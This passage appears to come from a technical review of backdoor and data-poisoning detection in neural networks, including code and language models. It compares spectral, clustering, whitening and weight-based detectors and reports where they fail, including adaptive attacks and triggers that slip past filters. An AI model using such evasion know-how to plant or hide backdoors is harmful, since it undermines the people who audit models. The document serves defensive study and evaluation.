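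The model is artificial because its trigger doesn't have to outweigh any real evidence. Still, the result fits Hayase and colleagues' single-pixel backdoor, which had some effect in cases where the spectral test failed.

Granziol and Flynn suggest that defenders examine another matrix, the Hessian, whose entries are the second derivatives of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Its large eigenvalues mark the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. They argue that the Hessian with respect to the weights is poorly suited to detecting poisoning. In linear regression, it is just the unnormalised covariance of the data, which a few slightly altered images barely change. The Hessian with respect to the input is more useful because it measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the image, and a backdoored network responds sharply to its trigger.

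In a test on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only marginally, but raised that of the input Hessian much more. The detection algorithms are preliminary, and this kind of theory is still young. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) is another high-dimensional analysis of backdoor attacks.

### Trained networks are not pure noise

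Both worked examples treat everything except the attack as pure noise, which is a poor description of a trained network. For Tran and colleagues' clean bird images, the first singular value was about 7% above the second, and the second was about 15% above the third. In pure noise, neighbouring values at the top would differ by about 1% or less.

Weights usually start random and acquire structure during training. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) examined the weight matrices of image classifiers from the small LeNet5 to the much larger AlexNet and Inception. In smaller and older networks, they found a size that separated signal from noise. State-of-the-art networks of the time instead had heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of large values falls off so slowly that there is no clear edge. Their longer paper, *Implicit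 Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), arranges spectra in a sequence that begins with near-random matrices, passes through noise with a few separate spikes, and later reaches heavy tails. The Marchenko–Pastur edge is a sensible cutoff only near the start of that sequence.

A test calibrated on independent Gaussian noise can produce many false alarms on other kinds of noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak applied such a test to matrices with no added signal. They found at least one significant component in 9% of the matrices when the noise was independent and Gaussian, 44% when it had heavier tails, 90% when it was correlated in blocks, and 98% when it was stronger in some directions than in others.

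A defender can instead calculate the threshold from the network's own spectrum, because Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem does not require Marchenko–Pastur noise. For a square matrix with singular values σᵢ, a strong enough rank-one change in a random direction creates a new top singular value z, where the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) equals one divided by the strength of the change. This average is largest just above the existing singular values and shrinks as z grows, so if the change is too weak, no z satisfies the equation and no singular value separates from the rest.

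Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, applied the version for rectangular matrices to the measured spectra of real language models. They scaled 18 low-rank adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which each layer first gained a leading direction that resembled none of the original ones. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one on 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers scored 83%, although finding the median requires running the scans first. Stronger evidence for the theory is that its predictions distinguished layers that had a new direction at the adapter's normal strength from those that did not, with a mean AUC of 0.89.

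The adapters in this study were ordinary, trained on mathematics or on following instructions. At normal strength, the larger adapters created new leading directions in none of OLMo-2's layers, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. A defender who treated every new outlier as tampering would flag nearly the whole Mistral adapter. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, spread its changes so thinly that they stayed far below the threshold in every layer. A backdoor installed that way might therefore leave no outlier in the full weight matrix.

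Large singular values can also exist before any fine-tuning. In one type of attention matrix in OLMo-2, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the edge of the rest of the spectrum. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) traces some outliers beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge to overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data.

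An unusually large singular value is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the defender knows what is normal for that layer. Classifiers built on singular values learn this from reference models. Subtracting the public model's weights helps in a different way, by lowering the noise that a hidden change has to exceed. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), singular directions from the weight differences exposed all five backdoored language models in one collection. Directions from the unsubtracted weights gave perfect detection for only two of the five and did no better than chance on another.

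## What did later activation methods add, and how much do they catch?

The spectral score of Tran and colleagues ranks the examples in a class, but the ranking doesn't show whether the class contains any poison. The score also measures along the direction of greatest variance, which may have nothing to do with the trigger. Later methods use the same representations and are designed to fix one or both of these problems.

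### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoored network gives the same answer for two reasons. It labels a real bird "bird" because of the bird's features, and a poisoned plane "bird" because it detects plane features together with the trigger. The activations for the two kinds of picture should therefore form separate groups in the network's last hidden layer.

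As with spectral signatures, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and examines one label at a time. Distances become less informative as the number of coordinates grows, so the defender first reduces each representation to a few coordinates with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. The defender then runs k-means clustering with two clusters. The algorithm picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the assignments settle.

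K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not a class is poisoned. The simplest way to tell the cases apart is to compare the sizes of the clusters. In the two-dimensional example with ten images, k-means puts the two poisoned images in one cluster and the eight clean ones in the other. Without the poisoned pair, it splits the eight clean images four and four. Chen and colleagues also found that clean classes in real data tended to split about equally. A defender who believes that an attacker could poison at most 20% of a class can treat a cluster smaller than that as suspicious.

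Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The example's score is b − a divided by the larger of the two, and the class's score is the average over its examples. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The check that takes the most computation is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it classifies the examples left out. If it gives most of them a different label, they are probably poisoned and came from the class with that label.

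In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones over 99% of the time. These tests used simple triggers and fairly small networks, and the method has done much worse elsewhere.

### A whitening example

SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, deals with natural variation that hides the poison. It does this mainly by whitening the data, which means rescaling them to have variance 1 in every direction.

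Suppose the representations of birds have two coordinates. The first separates close-ups from distant flocks and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker poisons 5% of the class, and the trigger shifts the poisoned pictures by 6 along the second coordinate without changing their spread. By the covariance formula, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance of the second coordinate, raising it from 1 to 2.71, which is still far below the first coordinate's variance of 100.

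| Treatment | Variance of first coordinate | Variance of second coordinate | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 100 | 2.71 | First coordinate |
| Whitening with the covariance of all the data | 1 | 1 | None |
| Whitening with the covariance of the clean data | 1 | 2.71 | Second coordinate |

Without whitening, the spectral score depends only on the first coordinate. Clean and poisoned pictures both score 100 on average, so the filter does no better than deleting pictures at random. The second coordinate would become the top direction only if the attacker shifted the poisoned pictures by about 46 instead of 6.

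Whitening with the covariance of the whole class doesn't solve the problem, because that covariance includes the poison. Dividing the second coordinate by √2.71 removes exactly the extra variance the defender is looking for. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same argument for many dimensions. After ordinary whitening, all directions have equal variance, so the top direction is effectively random and almost certainly not the poison's.

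If the defender whitens with the clean pictures' covariance instead, dividing the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, the second coordinate becomes the top direction. The clean pictures then score about 1.1 on average along that direction, and the poisoned ones about 33.5.

### How SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance

The defender doesn't know which pictures are clean, so SPECTRE uses a method from robust statistics to estimate the covariance of the clean majority. The method has a mathematical guarantee if the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution and there are enough clean examples. The number required grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of coordinates and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 4,096 coordinates and 5% poison, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion, far more than the 5,000 examples in a CIFAR-10 class.

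Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the representations onto a smaller number of leading singular directions. This makes the estimation practical, but with 50 directions d²/ε² is still a million, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from experiments. The results depend heavily on how many directions are kept. Keeping too few can discard the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many includes directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian, and the covariance estimate fails. Keeping 20 directions removed 76.5% of the poison on average over their attacks but none in the worst case. Their automatic choice, which tries many values and keeps the one that leaves the strongest signature, removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

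The same search identifies the target label. It found the correct label for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time, so the defender can delete examples only from that class.

The last step is a new outlier score. A strong attack can spread its signature over several directions, and a score based only on the top one misses some of the poison. The squared length of the whitened vector uses all the directions equally, but then a weak signature gets lost among them. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

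τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here h is an example's whitened representation, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. When α is 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by the number of directions. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the spectral score. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the bird example gives the second coordinate e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much weight as the first.

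One attack used 500 poisoned pictures with a single-pixel trigger. Filtering by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the dataset, filtering by squared length left 3, and filtering by the compromise score left none. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned pictures, squared length left 22 and the other two scores each left 5.

A further test compares the method without whitening, with ordinary whitening, and with robust whitening to measure how much the robust estimate contributes. In the attacks with several triggers, each poisoned picture carries only one trigger, which spreads the signature over more directions.

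| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

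Ordinary whitening helps in most of these cases, but it does harm in one, and it never comes close to the robust version.

The single-pixel failures of the 2018 method, described earlier, come from the same experiments. With 250 pictures of trucks labelled "deer", the attack success rate was 89.0% without a defence and 88.0% after filtering and retraining. With 125 pictures, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter deleted clean deer pictures and left most of the poison. Yet in Tran and colleagues' main results, on the same dataset and a similar network, the backdoor disappeared after retraining in every run with 250 poisoned pictures. The choice of classes and trigger, which the defender doesn't control, evidently makes a big difference.

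### Pooling the classes, and looking at correlations

Tang and colleagues proposed SCAn in 2021. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity shared by all examples of a class and a variation that differs between examples. In an image of a bird, the identity might represent the features that make it a bird, and the variation its pose or the lighting. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same covariance in every class, so it can estimate that covariance from many classes instead of relying on the one that may be poisoned.

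The method then tries to split each class into two groups with different identities but the same variation. According to *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), it compares how well one Gaussian and a mixture of two explain the class, and flags the class if the mixture fits much better. This makes it better suited than k-means to overlapping clusters, provided the two groups have the same covariance. Their covariances may differ if the poisoned pictures come from a source with more or less variety than the clean ones.

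The methods so far all depend on the poisoned examples having a different mean from the clean ones. Beatrix, by Ma and colleagues, looks at how neurons vary together within a single input. It computes a Gram matrix, which contains the products of the activations of each pair of channels, summed over positions in the image. (A channel is a set of neurons in a convolutional layer that look for the same feature at different positions.)

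Suppose an image has four positions. In a clean image, channel A has activation 1 at the first two positions and 0 at the others, while channel B has the reverse. The Gram entry for the pair is 0, because the two channels are never active at the same position. If a trigger makes B active at the same two positions as A, the entry becomes 2. Each channel's average activation is still 0.5, so a test of the averages would find no difference. Beatrix also computes the products after raising the activations to higher powers, which gives strong activations more weight. It compares the results with those of clean examples from the same class, so the defender needs some trusted data.

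### Four methods on the same six attacks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, triggers and amounts of poison all differ. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE under the same conditions. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned examples, or about 0.3% of the dataset, and averaged three runs. Six of their attacks came from earlier work and weren't designed to defeat these defences. (They also built two adaptive attacks of their own, which got past all four.)

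Each cell gives the share of poison removed and, in brackets, the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: a small patch | 99.9% | 98.0% (1.3%) | 100% (1.1%) | 99.1% (1.0%) | 100% (0.8%) |
| Blend: a faint image over the whole picture | 89.0% | 53.8% (58.6%) | 0% (87.8%) | 0% (87.8%) | 96.4% (5.7%) |
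| ISSBA: an invisible pattern that varies by picture | 95.3% | 63.5% (1.1%) | 0% (95.3%) | 91.8% (0.9%) | 100% (1.0%) |
| Dynamic: a generated trigger that varies by picture | 97.5% | 87.8% (72.4%) | 30.6% (69.7%) | 62.9% (46.3%) | 99.8% (7.7%) |
| CL: poisoned pictures with correct labels | 93.6% | 94.4% (40.8%) | 33.3% (62.2%) | 66.7% (32.9%) | 100% (1.6%) |
| TaCT: a trigger that works on one source class | 96.5% | 62.9% (96.4%) | 33.1% (65.2%) | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (1.7%) |
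| Clean data lost | | 4.2% to 4.4% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 4.9% | 0.2% |

SPECTRE is the best of the four and the only one that reduced every attack to below 10%. All four easily handled the small patch, which is the simplest attack in the table and the type that the early papers mostly used.

Several of the averages near 33% and 67% probably come from runs in which the method removed either all of the poison or none of it. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the correctly labelled poison on average and left an attack success rate of 62.2%. If it had removed all the poison in one run and none in the other two, the average success rate would be about the same, since two runs at 93.6% and one near zero average 62.4%. In that case, a defender with only one dataset could not rely on the method to remove a third of the poison.

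The share of poison removed also doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. Spectral signatures left about 55 poisoned images in each of the ISSBA and TaCT datasets. After retraining, the ISSBA backdoor had almost vanished, while the TaCT backdoor worked as well as before. In the Dynamic attack, only about 18 poisoned images remained on average, but the backdoor still worked 72.4% of the time.

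Spectral signatures delete far more clean data than SPECTRE because the filter removes 225 pictures, 1.5 times the number of poisoned pictures, from each of the ten classes, while SPECTRE removes 225 from only one. A defender who didn't know the amount of poison would have to choose a more cautious limit. On a dataset with no poison, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the pictures and reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE deleted 1.5%, and the other two methods deleted nothing.

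Smaller amounts of poison are harder to catch, even for SPECTRE. An attack with 50 Blend pictures succeeded 69.7% of the time. SPECTRE removed 84% of those pictures, and the success rate fell to 8.7% after retraining. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) examined datasets compressed into a few synthetic images. There, SPECTRE worked well in some cases but could not separate the poisoned images for CIFAR-10, although the researchers ran it only on the target class.

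### Hidden triggers and frozen features

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) used correctly labelled poisoned pictures that look like ordinary members of the target class and don't show the trigger. Each one's representation resembles that of a source picture with the trigger on it. The victim takes a network trained by someone else, here AlexNet, and trains only its last layer to distinguish two kinds of object. The resulting classifier labelled 98.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 43.7% of source pictures with the trigger.

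The researchers tested spectral signatures on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each target class had 800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, and the researchers specified which class to filter. The filter deleted 135 pictures from each target class. None of the deleted pictures were poisoned in eight of the ten pairs, while 55 and 8 were poisoned in the other two.

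Deleting 135 pictures at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned pictures must have been unusually close to the mean along the top direction. This is less surprising because spectral signatures rely on training to amplify the trigger, and the victim trained the network with its hidden layers frozen, so those layers could not learn to respond to it.

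The attack is less effective when the victim trains more of the network. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50.4% when the victim trained only the last layer to 64.6% when the victim trained the last three.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison with hidden triggers, ordinary patches and TaCT. Their ImageNet experiments had 800 clean and 400 poisoned pictures in each target class. Spectral signatures removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned pictures, and after retraining, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign pictures, the method removed 105, 23 and 215 of 800 poisoned pictures in three tests, at most 27%.

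The ImageNet figures look worse than they are, because the researchers deleted only 15% of each class, or 180 of 1,200 pictures. Even a perfect filter would have left 220 poisoned ones. In the best case, 174 of the 180 deleted pictures were poisoned. But results varied widely between pairs, and in two of the ten the filter removed fewer poisoned pictures than the 60 that random deletion would remove on average. It also did worse than random deletion in two of the three traffic-sign tests, where the random average would be 120.

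Activation clustering did not reliably distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. Silhouette scores for both ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14. At a threshold of 0.10, the method flagged about half of the poisoned ImageNet classes and 38% to 40% of the clean ones. At 0.15, it found almost no poisoned classes. When the researchers specified the poisoned class, the method identified 75% to 80% of the poisoned pictures on ImageNet and wrongly flagged 7% to 12% of the clean ones.

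SCAn, by contrast, was better at finding poisoned classes than poisoned pictures. It found 83% to 100% of the poisoned classes and flagged at most 7% of the clean ones. Within a poisoned traffic-sign class, however, it flagged about a third of the poisoned pictures and just over half of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. In that case, a defender could use SCAn to reject the dataset but not to remove the poisoned pictures from it.

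Wang and colleagues' method, PiDAn, sets aside the leading directions that account for at least 95% of the variance and looks for a shared pattern in what remains. Like SPECTRE, it is designed to find poison that may be hidden in directions with less variance. It identified over 95% of the poisoned pictures, with false positive rates of 3% to 4% on ImageNet and 12% to 13% on traffic signs. It needs some clean pictures to centre the data. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so the other methods may not have had the best possible settings.

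### Code models and language models

Much of the evidence on images comes from classifiers with about ten labels, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of code. An attacker adds code that never runs, or renames variables, and pairs the altered program with a fixed description. The study poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data for two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time, even with 1% poison.

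Defenders must choose which representation to use and how many singular directions to score examples along. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had earlier found that the outputs of the encoder (the part of the model that reads the code) and of its attention layer made the best representations, and that ten or more directions worked better than one. Later studies mostly used ten directions and deleted at most 1.5 times the amount of poison.

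The 2025 study compared this usual setting with 27 others, varying the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data deleted. Each table cell gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
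| Randomly generated code | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Changes that depend on the surrounding code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

A better setting reduced the attack success rate in five of the nine cases, though the paper counts six where the usual setting was suboptimal. In one of those five, the defense went from failing completely to succeeding almost completely. But the researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, which a defender can't do without already knowing how to test for the backdoor.

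The number of directions mattered most at 1% poison. The average attack success rate after filtering was 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. A small amount of poison adds too little variance to create the top direction, but it may still show up in one of the next few. SPECTRE keeps more than one direction for the same reason. The researchers conclude that fewer directions are better when there is more poison, but their figures give little support for this. The differences at 5% and 10% poison were only 6 and 2 percentage points, well within the uncertainty.

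No model was consistently the better source of representations. CodeBERT's gave lower average attack success rates for the first two kinds of trigger, and CodeT5's for the third. The kinds of poisoned code that the filter missed differed too. At 5% poison, with triggers that depended on the surrounding code, the examples missed with CodeBERT were longer on average than those caught, 164 tokens against 126. With CodeT5 they were shorter, 44 against 59. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

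As in the image tests, the share of poison caught poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with a successful defence (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.31 overall and close to zero at 5% and 10% poison. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers can use this second measure to compare filters without retraining a model for each one, but a defender can't calculate it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

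The study also runs a small test on a more recent language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50, along with other adjustments, halved the attack success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The rate stayed at 100% for the trigger that used the same code every time. All six measurements are multiples of 12.5%, so each may rest on as few as eight triggered examples.

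## Can a poisoned model be recognised from its weights alone?

The activation methods need the training data, so a defender who has only the finished model must work from its weights. The defender can look for a part of the model that differs unusually from the rest, such as the weights for one class, or apply a classifier trained on reference models labelled as clean or poisoned.

### A row that stands apart

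The last layer of an image classifier uses a separate row of weights to compute each class's score. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a backdoor raises the average weight in the target class's row.

Their argument starts from how training changes the rows. Let z be the representation of a training image and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to class i. Training adds

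η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z

to row i, where η is the learning rate and yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise. The factor yᵢ − pᵢ is positive only for the image's own label. In most image classifiers the coordinates of z are never negative, because the function just before the last layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Each image therefore pushes up the weights in its own label's row and pushes down those in the other rows. In clean data, only birds push up the "bird" row. If an attacker puts a trigger on pictures from every class and labels them "bird", then planes, cats and trucks push it up too.

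The detector averages the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. Q is the gap between the two largest averages divided by the range of all the averages. Suppose a network has eight classes, the target row averages 9 (in thousandths), and the other seven rows average −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The gap is then 7, the range is 13 and Q is 0.54. This exceeds 0.468, the 90% confidence threshold for eight values, so the defender would flag the model and know which class to suspect.

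Fields and colleagues tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from the programme that Reese and colleagues describe. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The test did worse when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. At a false positive rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but its results table gives 16.3%. The table is probably right, since it also shows that cutting the miss rate to 4.7% would mean flagging 44.6% of the clean models.

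The test also depends on what the target row's average would have been without the poison. In the example with eight classes, suppose the poison raised that average by 9. If it had started at −8 instead of 0, it would have ended at 1, among the other rows, and Q would be only 0.17. Something similar happened with a backdoored network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its target row's average rose, but from an unusually low starting point, and the test missed the backdoor.

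Fields and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which training kept the target row's average close to those of the other rows. The average was no longer an outlier, but accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. Many weights in the target row also ended up at almost the same small negative value. This was easy to see in a plot, but a defender checking only the averages would have missed it.

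### No outlier in models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same trace in models that read programs. They fine-tuned nine pretrained models on data with 2% to 5% poison, some to judge whether a piece of code was vulnerable and others to judge whether two pieces did the same thing. On the second task, the backdoors worked at least 97% of the time. Yet plots of the weights in the last layer's two rows showed no shift in the target row relative to the other.

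They then froze every layer except the last, to force the backdoor into it. Four of the resulting models had attack success rates above 60%, and their target rows had not visibly shifted either.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that triggers such as a line of code that never runs need smaller changes than a photo filter does. The mathematics may also be part of the reason, because Fields and colleagues' argument needs representations without negative coordinates, and those in language models often have them. The Q test also can't work with two classes, because the gap between the two averages is also their range, so Q is always 1. Hussain and colleagues compared the plots by eye instead, so they could have missed a small shift.

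### Summary statistics and a classifier

With labelled reference models, a defender doesn't need to know in advance which part of a poisoned model will look odd. One detector in the programme's final report, from the International Computer Science Institute, computes many statistics for each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer. It feeds them to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

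The simplest statistics, which describe the weights as a list of numbers, include the mean, the standard deviation, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread over the bars of a histogram. It is 3 bits if the weights fill eight bars equally and zero if they all fall in one.

Other statistics treat the layer as a matrix and use its singular values. A 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another with 5, 3, 1 and 1 both have a squared Frobenius norm of 36, so their weights have the same overall size. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, is 36/9 = 4 for the first matrix and 36/25 = 1.44 for the second. A low stable rank means that one direction dominates the layer. A backdoor could cause this, but trained networks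 often have a few dominant directions anyway.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that, in one set of image classifiers, the average Frobenius norm of the weights separated clean models from poisoned ones no better than chance. The poisoned models did not simply have larger weights, even though a poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. But a random forest given the norm of every layer separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly, so the pattern of norms across layers did contain some information about poisoning.

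### Neurons in a different order

Comparing individual weights between models is harder, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron A has incoming weights 2 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron B has incoming weights 0 and 4 and an outgoing weight of −1. For the input (1, 1), A produces 3 and B produces 4, so the output is 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. If B comes before A in the file, the output is still 5, but the first number in the weight matrix is now 0 instead of 2.

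A hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function. Reordering its neurons replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, P passes through it and cancels with Pᵀ, so the output stays the same. A layer with 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with more than a thousand digits, and nothing makes networks trained from different random weights settle on the same one.

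Reordering doesn't affect the singular values. If W₁ = UΣVᵀ, then PW₁ = (PU)Σ(Vᵀ). The columns of PU are the columns of U with their entries rearranged, so they still have length one and are still perpendicular. This makes (PU)ΣVᵀ a valid singular value decomposition of the reordered matrix, with the same Σ. (The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which the defender must first flatten into a matrix. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so the defender has to use the same one for every model.)

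The mean and the other simple statistics also stay the same, but they do not depend on how the weights are arranged. A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the same numbers as one with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), so these statistics are identical for both. But the singular values are 2 and 2 for the first matrix, and about 2.83 and 0 for the second.

Instead of choosing features by hand, a team at the research institute SRI built a neural network to learn them from raw weight matrices. Its output is the same for any order of the neurons. On small networks that detect malware in PDF files, it reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for SRI's histograms of weights and singular values. The hand-picked statistics from the Californian institute scored 0.99 in what appears to be the same round. SRI's network also ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card when given ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000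 weights.

### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues gave individual weights to a logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability that the model is poisoned. Before the regression, if the models shared a public starting model, they subtracted its weights. They then divided each layer's weights by their standard deviation and kept the 25 blocks of parameters that best separated clean from poisoned models. From these blocks they picked the 1,000 weights whose individual AUCs were furthest from 0.5.

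The method does not account for the order of the neurons, so Huster and colleagues also tried sorting each block's weights by size. Sorting makes the order irrelevant but discards the position of every weight. They compared the sorted and unsorted versions on models from the government programme and on models from a 2022 competition, whose backdoors were meant to evade detection.

| Starting point | Network and task | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
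|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Small convolutional network, digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained model | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained model | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained model | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

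Sorting helped three of the four groups that started from random weights and hurt all three that started from a pretrained model. Fine-tuned models mostly keep their neurons in the original order, so the positions still carry information. However, the unsorted version also scored 1.00 on game-playing agents trained from random weights. On the programme's leaderboard, both versions scored 0.99 for the street scenes, so the harm from sorting may be smaller than it appears in the table.

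### How the models were held out

Reese and colleagues report that the programme produced 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them poisoned. In most rounds, the organisers divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with its labels and kept the test set on NIST's computers, where each team's detector ran without internet access. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see the score, so they could have gradually fitted their detectors to the test models. The holdout set let the organisers check for this.

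In the one round where the organisers compared all three sets in detail, detectors often did better on the training models than on the test or holdout models. They did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had exploited repeated submissions.

The table gives the results for rounds 12 to 18. The middle columns are for the detector that used summary statistics. Reese and colleagues don't say whether its scores come from the test set or the holdout, so the comparison with Huster and colleagues' leaderboard scores may not be exact.

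| Round | Task | Summary statistics, AUC | Summary statistics, cross-entropy | Linear classifier, AUC | Best competing entry, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
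| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | – | – |

In round 18 the detector ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every model a 50% probability of being poisoned. It must have assigned a high probability to the wrong answer for some models.

According to Huster and colleagues, round 13 was difficult because the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and distribution. Their classifier did no better than guessing. The one method that scored above 0.8 searched for the trigger itself. The other rounds mostly measure whether a detector can recognise new models made by the same process as the ones it was trained on. A buyer who doesn't know how an attacker worked faces a problem closer to round 13.

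A detector can sometimes recognise poisoned models whose trigger differs from the one it was trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, using either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on models with one trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on models with the other, provided it sorted the weights.

Detection is also limited by the number of reference models available. Huster and colleagues' method generally needs about 50 models with the same architecture. An earlier round that mixed three language tasks with three architectures provided only about 23 for each combination, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added models from the test set to the training data, the average AUC on the holdout was 0.77. For the programme's large language models, the organisers released at most 12 training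 models per round.

### Do larger models hide backdoors better?

Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the summary statistics detected fewer backdoors as models grew. They suggest that this is because larger models have spare capacity. Suppose a backdoor has to raise a neuron's input by 1. If it can use ten connections that each carry a signal of 1, each weight must change by 0.1. With 1,000 such connections, each weight needs to change by only 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models.

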